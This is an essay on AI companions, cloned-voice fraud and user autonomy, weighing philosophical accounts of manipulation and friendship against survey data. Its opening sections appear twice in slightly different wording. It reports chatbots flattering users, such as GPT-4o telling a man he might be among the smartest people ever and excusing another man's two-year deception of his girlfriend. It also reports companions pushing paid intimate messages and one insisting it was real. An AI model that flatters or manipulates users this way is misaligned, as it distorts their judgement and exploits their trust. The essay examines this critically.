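# AI companions, cloned voices and user autonomy

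## What AI companions and cloned voices are, and what autonomy means

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, even if its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. A voice clone is computer-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Both raise questions about autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own beliefs and choices, but the answers may well differ. A companion influences its user over months, while a cloned voice influences its listener within minutes. Companion users also normally know that they are talking to a machine, whereas fraud with a cloned voice works only while the listener doesn't know the voice is fake.

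In *Synthetic lovers*, Bennato (2026) draws on press reports to tell the story of Brandie, a 49-year-old teacher in Texas who has been married for eleven years. For months she also had an AI companion she called Daniel, which ran on GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. When she named it, it replied that it was proud to be her Daniel. She talked to it aloud on her commute and took it to the aquarium. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and Brandie went through what she described as the stages of grief. She then moved Daniel's stored memories to another company's service and paid for a premium subscription there. Nobody had deceived her about what Daniel was, so any risk to her autonomy lay in how the attachment had formed and in who had the power to end it.

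In May 2026, a stranger telephoned Deborah Del Mastro of San Francisco and told her that he had kidnapped her adult daughter Sarah and had someone she needed to talk to, according to Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026). She believed that the voice she then heard was Sarah's. The call lasted for hours and cost her about $5,400, Bîzgă (2026) reports, while her daughter was safe the whole time. The use of AI is suspected but not confirmed, so the voice may have been a human actor's. The fraud relied on Del Mastro's existing bond with her daughter, not on any bond with the caller.

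### How a chatbot keeps up a friendship

A chatbot is built around a language model, which takes a stretch of text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. The model itself retains nothing from one request to the next, so the user's sense of a continuing friend depends partly on other software, which assembles the text for the model to continue.

That text usually begins with a persona, a set of written instructions, often hidden from the user, that describe how the chatbot should behave. Companies that sell companion apps use the persona to define a character. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five such apps, quotes store descriptions that offer a "Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Users of general-purpose chatbots can add their own instructions.

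## What AI companions and cloned voices are, and what autonomy means

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the company sells it for that purpose. A voice clone is computer-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Both raise questions about autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own beliefs and choices, but the answers may well differ. A companion influences its user over months, and the user normally knows it is a machine, whereas a cloned voice influences its listener within minutes. Fraud with a cloned voice works only while the listener doesn't know the voice is fake.

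*Synthetic lovers* (Bennato, 2026) retells, from press reports, the story of Brandie, a 49-year-old teacher in Texas who has been married for eleven years. For months she had a companion she called Daniel, which ran on GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. When she named it, the chatbot replied that it was proud to be her Daniel. She talked to it aloud on her commute and took it to the aquarium. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, and Brandie went through what she described as the stages of grief. She eventually moved Daniel's stored memories to another platform and paid for a premium subscription to keep the relationship going. Nobody had deceived her about what Daniel was, so if her autonomy was at risk, it was because of how the attachment had formed and who had the power to end it.

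In a quite different case in May 2026, a stranger telephoned Deborah Del Mastro of San Francisco, claimed to have kidnapped her adult daughter Sarah, and told her there was someone she needed to talk to, according to Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026). Del Mastro believed she was hearing her daughter ask for help. Bîzgă (2026) reports that the call lasted for hours and cost her about $5,400, while her daughter was safe. The use of AI is suspected but not confirmed, so the voice may have been a human actor's. The fraud exploited Del Mastro's bond with her daughter, since she had none with the caller.

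### How a chatbot keeps up a friendship

A chatbot is built around a language model, which takes a stretch of text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. On its own, the model retains nothing from one request to the next. The user's sense of talking to the same friend over time therefore depends partly on other software, which assembles the text for the model to continue.

That text usually begins with a persona, a set of instructions for how the chatbot should behave, which users often can't see. Companies that sell companion apps use the persona to define a character. One of the five apps studied in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) is advertised as a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". Users of general-purpose chatbots can add their own instructions. Among Americans who use chatbots for social or personal purposes, 28% have told the bot how to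 treat them and 19% have given it a name, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). But *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 75% of regular users leave the tone settings unchanged, so most of them get the tone the company chose.

To give the companion a memory, the software saves facts from earlier conversations (a sister's name, a bad week at work) and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads before replying. Brandie could move Daniel to a different model because much of what made Daniel particular to her was a set of stored notes that she could transfer.

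In voice mode, the user talks and the chatbot answers aloud, with pauses and intonation, so a conversation can last through a drive or an evening. But among the regular users in Enock and Margetts's study, 87% rely mainly on text and only 1% mainly on voice.

Training partly explains why the replies are so often warm. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers typically show people two or more replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a second model that predicts which replies people will like, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Some companies also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ordinary users. In both cases, people judge a reply on the spot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that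 developers train models on approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. If raters slightly prefer replies that flatter them, the model's replies drift towards flattery, even if no one at the company intended it.

One example is GPT-4o after an update in April 2025. When a user asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, the chatbot answered that he might be closer to it than he realised. The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew the update, but that the earlier version was still prone to flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

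Kirk and colleagues use "relationship-seeking behaviour" to mean chatbot behaviour that invites a bond. It includes flattery, humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. They gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another language model, GPT-4.1, score the replies from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, which is steep on a scale of that size. The trend alone does not establish that training on ratings caused the rise, and a human panel might have scored the replies differently.

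People ordinarily meet fluent, responsive language only from other people, and they read it as a sign of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing a face in a cloud and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They argue that, as with the cloud, knowing the truth may not be enough to stop the impression. The result is synthetic intimacy, a user's sense of closeness to a system that produces signs of care and familiarity. This feeling is not evidence that the system cares about the user.

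### How voice cloning works

A voice clone needs far fewer components. One part converts a short recording of a person into a numerical description of their voice, including pitch, timbre and accent but not the words they spoke. A second part uses this description to generate speech from any new text in that voice. Because the voice and the words are separate inputs, the output can contain sentences the person never said.

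The same principle can serve someone who is losing their voice to illness, or an actor who has licensed theirs. It becomes impersonation when a listener takes the speech for the real person. Nobody knows how often criminals do this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Del Mastro's case illustrates the difficulty of collecting such data, since victims seldom have a recording to examine afterwards.

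### How many people use companions

The data on companions are better, though confusing. Before their experiment began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample that matched the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product built for companionship, compared with 68% who had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. The participants were willing to talk to a chatbot for a study, which may have raised the figures somewhat.

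More recent survey figures range from 4% to 27%, depending heavily on the question. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. The centre's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share using them for companionship at 4%. Three months later the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University reported a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, of which amusement was by far the most common. Only 20% of that group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which comes to about 5% of adult internet users and is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

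The British figures also diverge, probably because the surveys recruited people differently. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 20% had at some point tried a companion platform such as Replika, nearly a third of them only once or twice. They recruited respondents through an online panel, and 93% had used a chatbot of some kind. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools, based on a survey of 7,533 people that included face-to-face interviews. Of those users, 12% use the tools for conversation, which is between 6% and 7% of all adults. Online panels probably attract people who are comfortable with technology, so Ofcom's lower figure deserves some weight. A fair reading is that perhaps one adult in twenty in either country regularly uses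 a chatbot for companionship, while a much larger group has at some time brought a personal problem to one.

Specialist apps account for a small part of AI companionship. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially, for an average of about five and a half hours a week. Three quarters named a general-purpose chatbot as their companion, and a fifth named a dedicated app. Many such users never went looking for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often arises by accident during ordinary tasks. BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) profiles a woman named Rae, who went to ChatGPT after a difficult divorce for advice on diet, supplements and skincare, and fell in love with the persona she came to call Barry. This matters for autonomy because a person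 who drifts into a relationship has had no moment to decide whether to have it.

### What autonomy means

The best-known modern accounts of autonomy begin with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Harry Frankfurt, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and doesn't want it to move him, while the other is content to have it. Frankfurt concluded that when the first addict takes the drug, a force other than his own moves him. This isn't true of the second addict, even though he behaves in the same way.

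Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. Yurina Noguchi, a 32-year-old call-centre operator in Japan whom Bennato also describes, held a legally non-binding wedding ceremony with an AI persona called Klaus. She has set Klaus up to steer her away from skipping work or avoiding social obligations. In Dworkin's terms, she has formed a view about which of her inclinations she should follow, and has configured the persona to support it.

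A difficulty for both philosophers is that an influence may produce the very endorsement that is supposed to justify it. A user who has spent a year with an admiring chatbot may approve of the relationship because the year has changed them. Dworkin recognized this problem in the 1970s and required "procedural independence", meaning that other people must not have distorted the person's reflection through manipulation or deception. John Christman, in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), focused instead on how the desire arose. He argued that a desire is a person's own only if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. This standard is demanding, and arguably few human tastes would meet it if their origins were fully examined. But it does exclude desires that a person approves of but would object to having acquired in that way.

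In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz added that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances. Someone who reflects very well but has no acceptable alternatives is still not leading an autonomous life.

These accounts can make the autonomous person sound rather solitary. Relational theorists reply that people acquire the capacity for self-government from parents, teachers and friends, and keep it with their help. Jennifer Nedelsky's "Reconceiving Autonomy" (1989) and Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) develop this view. People form considered views partly through friends who take their doubts seriously or object to bad plans. Some relational theorists go further and hold that a person's standing among others is itself a component of autonomy, so that someone under another's domination is not autonomous, however content they may be.

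Under relational accounts, a companion can support autonomy or undermine it. Needing something is not in itself a loss of autonomy on these accounts, since everyone needs other people. One respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, who is very isolated because of ill health, relies on AI to meet their social needs. For such a person, a patient listener may support self-government. But autonomy can suffer if a companion crowds out friends who would have objected to a bad plan. The term "emotional dependence" is therefore best kept for needing a system for comfort to the point that separation distresses the user or the user neglects other sources of support. Fondness or regular use alone is not enough.

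Together, these theories support a working definition of autonomy as governing one's own beliefs and choices for reasons one would endorse on reflection, with a real ability to refuse or leave.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest of the four terms. It covers any change in someone's beliefs or choices through communication, fair or unfair. Rational persuasion, a fair form, offers reasons that the other person can examine and reject. Deception deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion uses threats to make every option but one unacceptable, and it is done openly because a threat works only if the victim notices it.

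In "Online Manipulation" (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator steers another person's decision-making, typically by exploiting a weakness in it, and the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. The three writers consider deception one of several means of manipulation. Coercion differs from manipulation, in their view, because the coerced person knows who is doing what to them.

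Del Mastro's call combined several of these. The demand for money was coercive in form, and she understood it. Its premise was a deception, and the voice served as evidence for it. A flattering companion, by contrast, makes no threat and may say nothing false. But if the user cannot see that a preference for being agreed with has shaped its replies, the influence fits the definition of manipulation fairly well.

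Defining manipulation as hidden influence is open to objections, since guilt-tripping is often visible to its target and still seems manipulative. Michael Klenk, in "(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless" (2022), argues that the wrong lies in the manipulator's indifference to whether the influence reveals the other person's reasons to them. A broader definition, that manipulation gets its result by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement, accommodates both views. Requiring intention is also a problem, because philosophers mostly wrote these definitions with human manipulators in mind, and a chatbot may drift into flattery during training without anyone having planned it.

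The hidden-influence definition also makes manipulation hard to measure through self-reports. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of US chatbot users say they have felt manipulated. If successful manipulation goes unnoticed, that figure leaves out the people it worked on best. It may also include some who merely disliked an answer.

### Two tests

Two tests avoid some of these disputes because they depend on the person being influenced rather than on what the influencer intended. The first is whether the person would endorse the influence if they saw how it worked. The second is whether they can still refuse it or leave.

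The first test draws on Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman. A cloned voice used in a fraud fails it because the fraud depends on the listener not knowing the voice is cloned. Companions are usually harder to judge. Brandie knew that Daniel was software, but she could know that without knowing how ratings, instructions and stored notes had produced its warmth. People who learn those details might not mind, or they might feel cheated. The test is also hypothetical, so researchers can only approach it indirectly, for instance by explaining the mechanism to users and asking them again, or by looking for later regret. Christman's worry also applies here, since a user whose standards the companion has already changed is not an ideal judge of it.

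The second test, which owes more to Raz and the relational theorists, is a matter of degree. Del Mastro could physically hang up at any moment, but she believed her daughter might die if she did. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* describes a similar call to Carol Colacicco, who heard a sobbing voice that seemed to be her daughter's but saw through the scam before paying any of the $25,000 at stake. Refusal is therefore possible even under that pressure, though it would be harsh to conclude that those who pay were meaningfully free to refuse. Users of a companion can always leave in the technical sense, but leaving is emotionally hard. Brandie left GPT-4o when she had to, but she took Daniel with her, so her case doesn't show whether she could have left him.

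## The view that these systems undermine autonomy

Critics of AI companions can grant that users know they are talking to software. Their complaint is about what the software then does to people's judgement. Different critics have supplied different parts of the case, and it is strongest as a chain of claims:

1. A companion produces signs of care that no one behind it feels.
2. The user grows attached to it (empirical).
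3. Attachment makes the user less likely to question what the companion tells them, and makes leaving costly (empirical).
4. The operator, meaning the company that runs the companion, profits when the user stays longer, confides more or spends more (empirical).
5. The user cannot see how the operator has tuned the replies (empirical).
6. The user would therefore not endorse the influence if they saw how it worked, and cannot easily refuse it or leave. It fails both tests of autonomy.

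The claim about care is partly philosophical, since it depends on whether a language model could feel anything. Critics assume that it can't, and many users seem to share a version of that view. *AI and My Values* (2026) examined how people see an AI system's grasp of their values after casual conversations. In that study, 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% accepted that it can have them.

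To reach their conclusion, critics also need evidence that users would object if they learned how the company had tuned the replies. People may fail to notice an influence and still be glad of it once someone explains it. All the critics' claims must also hold for the same person. Someone may be very fond of a companion but ignore its advice about money, while someone else believes every answer without being attached to it.

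The link between attachment and scrutiny is probably the least secure. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, cites a study in which participants rated flattering replies as more trustworthy than balanced ones and were more likely to want to return to the flattering AI for advice. This is suggestive, but flattery differs from attachment, since even a stranger can flatter. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that making chatbots useful may also give them traits that get past the ways people normally vet information. The general assumption that manipulative technology reduces autonomy is similarly insecure. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argued that only empirical testing could establish it, and trials of dependence and experiments on persuasion can provide part of that testing.

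### Profiting from loneliness and from trust

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) gives the most developed account of the operator's interest. Its title comes from "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. Muldoon and Parke think AI companions can work like this for lonely people. The operator sells relief from loneliness, but a customer who finds enough human company may stop paying. They call this the "engagement-wellbeing paradox".

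Critics describe three ways AI companions can undermine autonomy. First, constant affirmation draws users into confiding more, until the companion becomes a main way of managing their feelings. Second, the company has complete control over the companion and can change its personality or add a new charge without asking the user. Third, users who turn to the companion instead of people may lose the skills and inclination that human relationships require.

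Some of these objections concern wellbeing more than autonomy. A one-sided relationship may be poor but freely chosen, like many people's devotion to a singer. Losing other relationships affects autonomy more directly, because it removes the alternatives that Raz thought a self-governing person must have. The company's control also matters, at least to relational theorists who count domination as a loss of autonomy, because users may have no say in how the company later changes a companion, even if they chose all its traits.

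The strength of the incentive depends on how the company makes money. A company that charges a flat subscription wants customers not to cancel, but an extra hour of conversation brings in no revenue and adds to its computing costs. Advertising gives it a reason to want the extra hour. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three US cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising of the kind social media companies sell could raise this fivefold. Paid add-ons already create a similar incentive. Some users received unsolicited voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a caption saying it felt "a bit intimate" to send one.

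Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that these dynamics don't affect every user. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, arguing that the companies behind them have quite different financial incentives. This is a large omission, since most people who use AI for company use these chatbots.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes a dilemma that arises when people trust an AI agent that seems supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. Erickson sorts the possible harms into covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. The idea grew out of an earlier paper, *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025), on advertising in conversational search, which few people use for companionship.

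Erickson adds that the argument doesn't depend on love or loneliness. A person who asks a chatbot which mattress to buy only has to trust the answer. They could stop using the chatbot tomorrow without regret and still have bought the wrong mattress for someone else's reasons. The argument then applies to far more people, but the part about leaving is weaker, because trust alone doesn't make leaving painful.

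The commercial side of Erickson's argument has become less hypothetical. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's decision to run advertisements in ChatGPT. ScheerPost's *The Next Dark Pattern* (2026) quotes her warning that users had confided in it partly because they "believed they were talking to something that had no ulterior agenda". ScheerPost also reports research in which people failed to notice advertisements hidden in a chatbot's replies, and even preferred the replies that contained them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, but now promises that the company can carry advertisements and keep users' trust. The threat to autonomy depends largely on whether the advertiser's money affects the answer itself, since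 a labelled advertisement next to an honest answer is an ordinary advertisement. Erickson's typology classifies other possible harms but does not measure how often they occur.

### Counterfeit people and cloned voices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about everyone else as well as the user. In an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023, he called AI systems that can pass for human "counterfeit people" and described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces the main passages. Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them along, as it does with counterfeit money. He also wanted a technical equivalent of the hidden pattern that protects most banknotes, with severe penalties for anyone who disabled it.

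Dennett feared that fake testimony would harm even people who never encounter it, just as forged banknotes make everyone check their change. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he called the destruction of trust the most pressing danger, ahead of lost jobs or changes in warfare. Losing that trust threatens autonomy because people govern their beliefs largely by deciding whom to believe, and voters can consent to a government only if they are informed. Someone who can no longer tell real witnesses from fake ones may be fooled, or may give up and believe nobody. Dennett, who described himself as an alarmist, also forecast that civilisation might not survive. That forecast rests on an analogy with evolution, in which software copies itself, mutates and escapes control, and it goes well beyond what any case of fraud could show.

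Several readers at Daily Nous thought that Dennett had undercut himself. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict its behaviour. They asked why a convincing chatbot would be counterfeit if that is enough for a mind. Another reader answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, which seems right. The puzzle hardly arises with a cloned voice, because a copy of a daughter's voice on the telephone isn't the daughter, however we define a person.

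Cloned voices fit Dennett's argument much better than the other two. Muldoon and Parke describe a product that builds an attachment over months and earns money from it. A fraudster with a voice clone doesn't need to build an attachment, because the listener already loves the real person. Erickson's dilemma begins with trust in an AI agent, but the victim of a cloned voice may never have used one. The clone works by passing for a voice the victim trusts, such as a daughter's. The harm also spreads as Dennett expected, because a parent who has heard of such calls may hesitate when a child really is in trouble.

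Companions fit Dennett's argument less well. A chatbot sold as a chatbot isn't passing for anyone, just as toy money isn't counterfeit. But simulations of real individuals are only one part of the class that Dennett condemned, as the philosopher John Danaher notes on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus (2026) revives Dennett's proposal and asks for a ban on copying living people's voices and images without their express consent, with exceptions such as obvious parody. He would also forbid chatbots to use the first person. The rule on voices follows naturally from Dennett's concern with forgery. The first-person rule would affect companions, but it needs a different defence. A mark that every telephone could detect would ruin a fraudster's call, but Brandie already knew that Daniel was software and was attached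 to him anyway.

### Whether software can manipulate

People usually think that manipulation requires intent and that language models have none, so a companion may seem unable to manipulate its user. Some philosophical accounts support this objection. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses Robert Noggle's view that manipulators intend to trick people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This view fits a telephone fraudster well, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that became flattering as an unintended result of training.

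Klenk's own account defines manipulation as influence used without regard for whether it reveals the other person's reasons to them. The influence must have a goal, but nobody has to intend the manipulation, and the goal can be a function, such as keeping people watching. His example is a website owner who lets software test several page designs and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The winning design might trick customers even though nobody planned it, and nobody was trying to show them their reasons for buying. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) applies the same reasoning to YouTube's "watch next" feature. He also applies it to the fraudster who fakes a message from a distressed child, because the fraudster wants the money and would use any method that worked.

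Klenk suggests detecting this indifference by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. In one exchange that Schneier describes, a user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, though unconventional, seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A reply meant to help him see his reasons would surely have mentioned that he had been lying to her. Klenk would treat this difference as a sign of manipulation, and finding it doesn't require evidence that the company intended to manipulate users.

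But the definition may cover too much. Klenk himself sees a risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would make the label useless. The definition may also cover ordinary kindness. A friend who sits with someone in tears and says "I'm here" is trying to have an effect, mostly without revealing reasons. Until someone explains what revealing reasons involves in such cases, it will be hard to use Klenk's account to tell a companion's comfort from its flattery.

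The alternative is to attribute the intention to the operator. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, apply their idea of manipulation as hidden influence to information technology, which they treat as a means that one person uses on another. On this view, the company or the fraudster manipulates and the software is the instrument, which has the advantage of identifying someone to hold responsible. This works for a paid recommendation that a company disguises as friendly advice, and for a fraudster's use of a cloned voice. The flattery in GPT-4o is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI apparently didn't intend it. One could answer that a company that discovers such an effect and leaves it in place has made a choice. This seems a fair basis for blame, but it means that the same flattering reply becomes manipulative only once the company finds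 out.

Critics can accept either account, because both tests of autonomy concern the user, and a companion could fail them without having intentions. The objection about intentions therefore matters mainly for deciding who is to blame.

### What a user who knows can still miss

The other objection is that nothing is hidden, because companion users know that they are talking to a machine. Klenk points out that people who define manipulation as hidden influence have to specify what must be hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence was produced. A notice that the user is talking to an AI discloses only part of how the influence was produced, and does not disclose the intended outcome or the psychological mechanism.

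People can know that they are talking to an AI without knowing how it is steering them. A shopper who knows that a salesperson works on commission can discount the advice. The same shopper may have no idea whether a chatbot recommended a product because the product suits them, because raters had liked replies of that kind, or because somebody paid. In the study that Schneier cites, participants presumably all knew that the replies came from an AI, but they could not tell flattering replies from objective ones, and both seemed equally neutral to them.

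Taking part in the design may not do much to protect users' autonomy. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) examined AI agents that people personalised to represent their own views. Participants endorsed the agents' views as their own despite clear differences in how the agents expressed them. The developers' training decisions had also shaped the agents in ways that individual users could not see. The study didn't concern companions, but someone who has named a companion and written its character may easily make the same mistake.

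People can also respond the same way despite what they know, as with the face in the cloud. Muldoon and Parke borrow the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic reaction that conflicts with what a person believes. Klenk gives the example of buyers at a house viewing who realise that the agent has arranged the smell of fresh cookies to tempt them. In his view, the agent manipulates them even though they are fully aware of it. He adds that defining manipulation as hidden puts part of the burden on its victims, who are then expected to get better at spotting it.

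The reply has limits, however, because nobody sees exactly how their friends influence them, and most people wouldn't call that a loss of autonomy. Yurina Noguchi wrote her persona's instructions herself and wants it to steer her away from skipping work, so at least that part of its influence is visible and welcome. To make their case against a particular companion, critics have to identify something that the user can't see and would reject. Almost anyone would agree that a secret payment for a recommendation qualifies, but warmth that comes from training on other people's ratings is a much less clear case.

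## The view that users choose freely and benefit

An adult has made a free choice, by ordinary standards, if they know that a companion is software, say that it makes their life better and could delete it tomorrow. Defenders of AI companions think critics must show what is wrong with that choice. The philosophers Lott and Hasselberger, who note that many people feel ambivalent about such relationships, quote a user with friends and family who says of a companion called Mina that "she fills in some too quiet corners in my everyday life". The remark doesn't suggest confusion or compulsion. But defenders still have to explain what such a relationship could be worth if, as most people assume, only the user feels anything.

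### Danaher's case for robot friendship

John Danaher takes up that question in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships of utility and of pleasure from a higher kind, virtue friendship, in which two people share values and make each other better. Critics think that a machine could only imitate virtue friendship. Ryland (2021), in *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, sets out Danaher's reply in order to criticise it. In outline, it runs:

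1. Virtue friendship requires mutuality (shared values and interests), authenticity (honest self-presentation), equality, and diversity (contact in varied parts of life).
2. Human friends are never perfectly equal and rarely share every part of their lives, so imperfect equality and diversity must be enough.
3. Robots can meet that standard now or will soon. They are better than people at some things and worse at others, and they could accompany a person almost anywhere.
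4. Between human friends, mutuality and authenticity amount to "certain consistent performances". Friends say and do things that suggest shared interests, and they rarely do anything that suggests ulterior ones.
5. A robot can give the same performances.
6. A robot can therefore be a virtue friend.

Danaher uses the point about performances to answer the demand for mutual feeling. People can't look into a friend's mind, so they infer affection from what the friend says and does. Danaher sees no good reason to accept this evidence from a human and reject it from a machine. In an earlier essay on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he conceded that this was "a tough sell".

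One reason is that people have evidence besides behaviour. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, points out that people know their own feelings at first hand and can reasonably suppose that other humans have them too. They also know roughly how a language model works, and predicting the next piece of text seems unlikely to produce affection. He compares this to watching a play, where the audience doesn't take the feelings on stage as real, however good the acting, because it knows the performers are actors. This seems to me a sound reply to Danaher's claim that performances are all anyone has to go on.

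Ryland is willing to call some robots friends but thinks Danaher's standard for friendship is too low. Her phone's voice assistant will always talk about dinosaurs with her, but she doesn't think that makes it her friend. A stricter standard would require some unprompted behaviour, and in 2021 she thought few robots, if any, could meet it. Chatbots have since come closer. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a companion that started conversations itself and sometimes said it was bored and wanted to change the subject. Ryland proposes that friendship comes in degrees, with mutual good will as the minimum. But whether software can have good will is about as disputed as whether it can have feelings.

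Even if this argument fails, Danaher can still defend companions with a weaker claim, that friendships of pleasure and utility don't need mutual feeling and can be one-sided. He writes that a tennis partner might lie about his job and family without spoiling the pleasure of the match. Soldiers in Iraq gave a bomb-disposal robot called Boomer a funeral with a 21-gun salute, presumably without believing that it had loved them. The weaker claim is enough for the question of autonomy, since people can have good reasons to want a relationship that falls short of the ideal.

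Critics may reply that easy company will crowd out better friendships. Danaher doubts that anyone will be forced to live with robots alone, and he suggests that a robot could improve some human friendships, for example by taking over the care that makes one friend dependent on the other. Only evidence from users can settle these predictions.

Danaher is less convincing on manipulation. He asks how a robot acting for its manufacturer's benefit differs from the betrayals common among human friends. Perhaps it doesn't, but people don't usually think betrayal is compatible with friendship. The pay-to-hear voice messages that Muldoon and Parke describe would fail Danaher's own requirement that friends rarely show ulterior interests.

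### Real feelings about invented characters

People also have strong feelings about characters who never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* gives the example of a theatregoer who feels Mercutio's death keenly but doesn't challenge Tybalt to a duel. The philosopher Colin Radford argued in 1975 that such emotions are irrational, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* describes decades of attempts to answer him. Even if Radford was right, hardly anyone would say that a reader who cries over a novel has lost control of their life.

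Several philosophers think that chatbot users engage in make-believe, much as theatre audiences do. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes one form of this, "imaginative affirmation", in which the user treats "she understands me" as true in imagination, perhaps while believing the opposite, and doesn't rely on it when making plans. If users are doing this, the critics' complaint that nobody feels the care on display applies equally to the theatre.

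Interviews suggest this view describes some users well. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a man who was deeply attached to his Replika companion still separated its "make-believe" world from real life. But about half of the Replika users interviewed attributed genuine humanlike qualities to theirs. Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis on robot friendship, distinguishes people who imagine that a robot is their friend from people who believe it, and considers some of the believers deluded.

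Some companions make it harder to keep fiction and reality separate because, unlike an actor playing the dying Mercutio, they claim that what they portray is real. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that told her its existence was not something she needed to believe in, because "it was simply the truth".

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, also treats chatbots as fictional characters. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he thinks this explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory or switching it off. This explanation fits casual users better than Brandie, who grieved for Daniel, or the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* who felt morally responsible for their companions. Roberts warns that a likeable character who comments on real news may persuade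 people of things that are false. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, conclude that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns. The comparison does show that having feelings for a companion is not in itself a loss of autonomy, but it is much less reassuring about advice that users take from a companion and act on.

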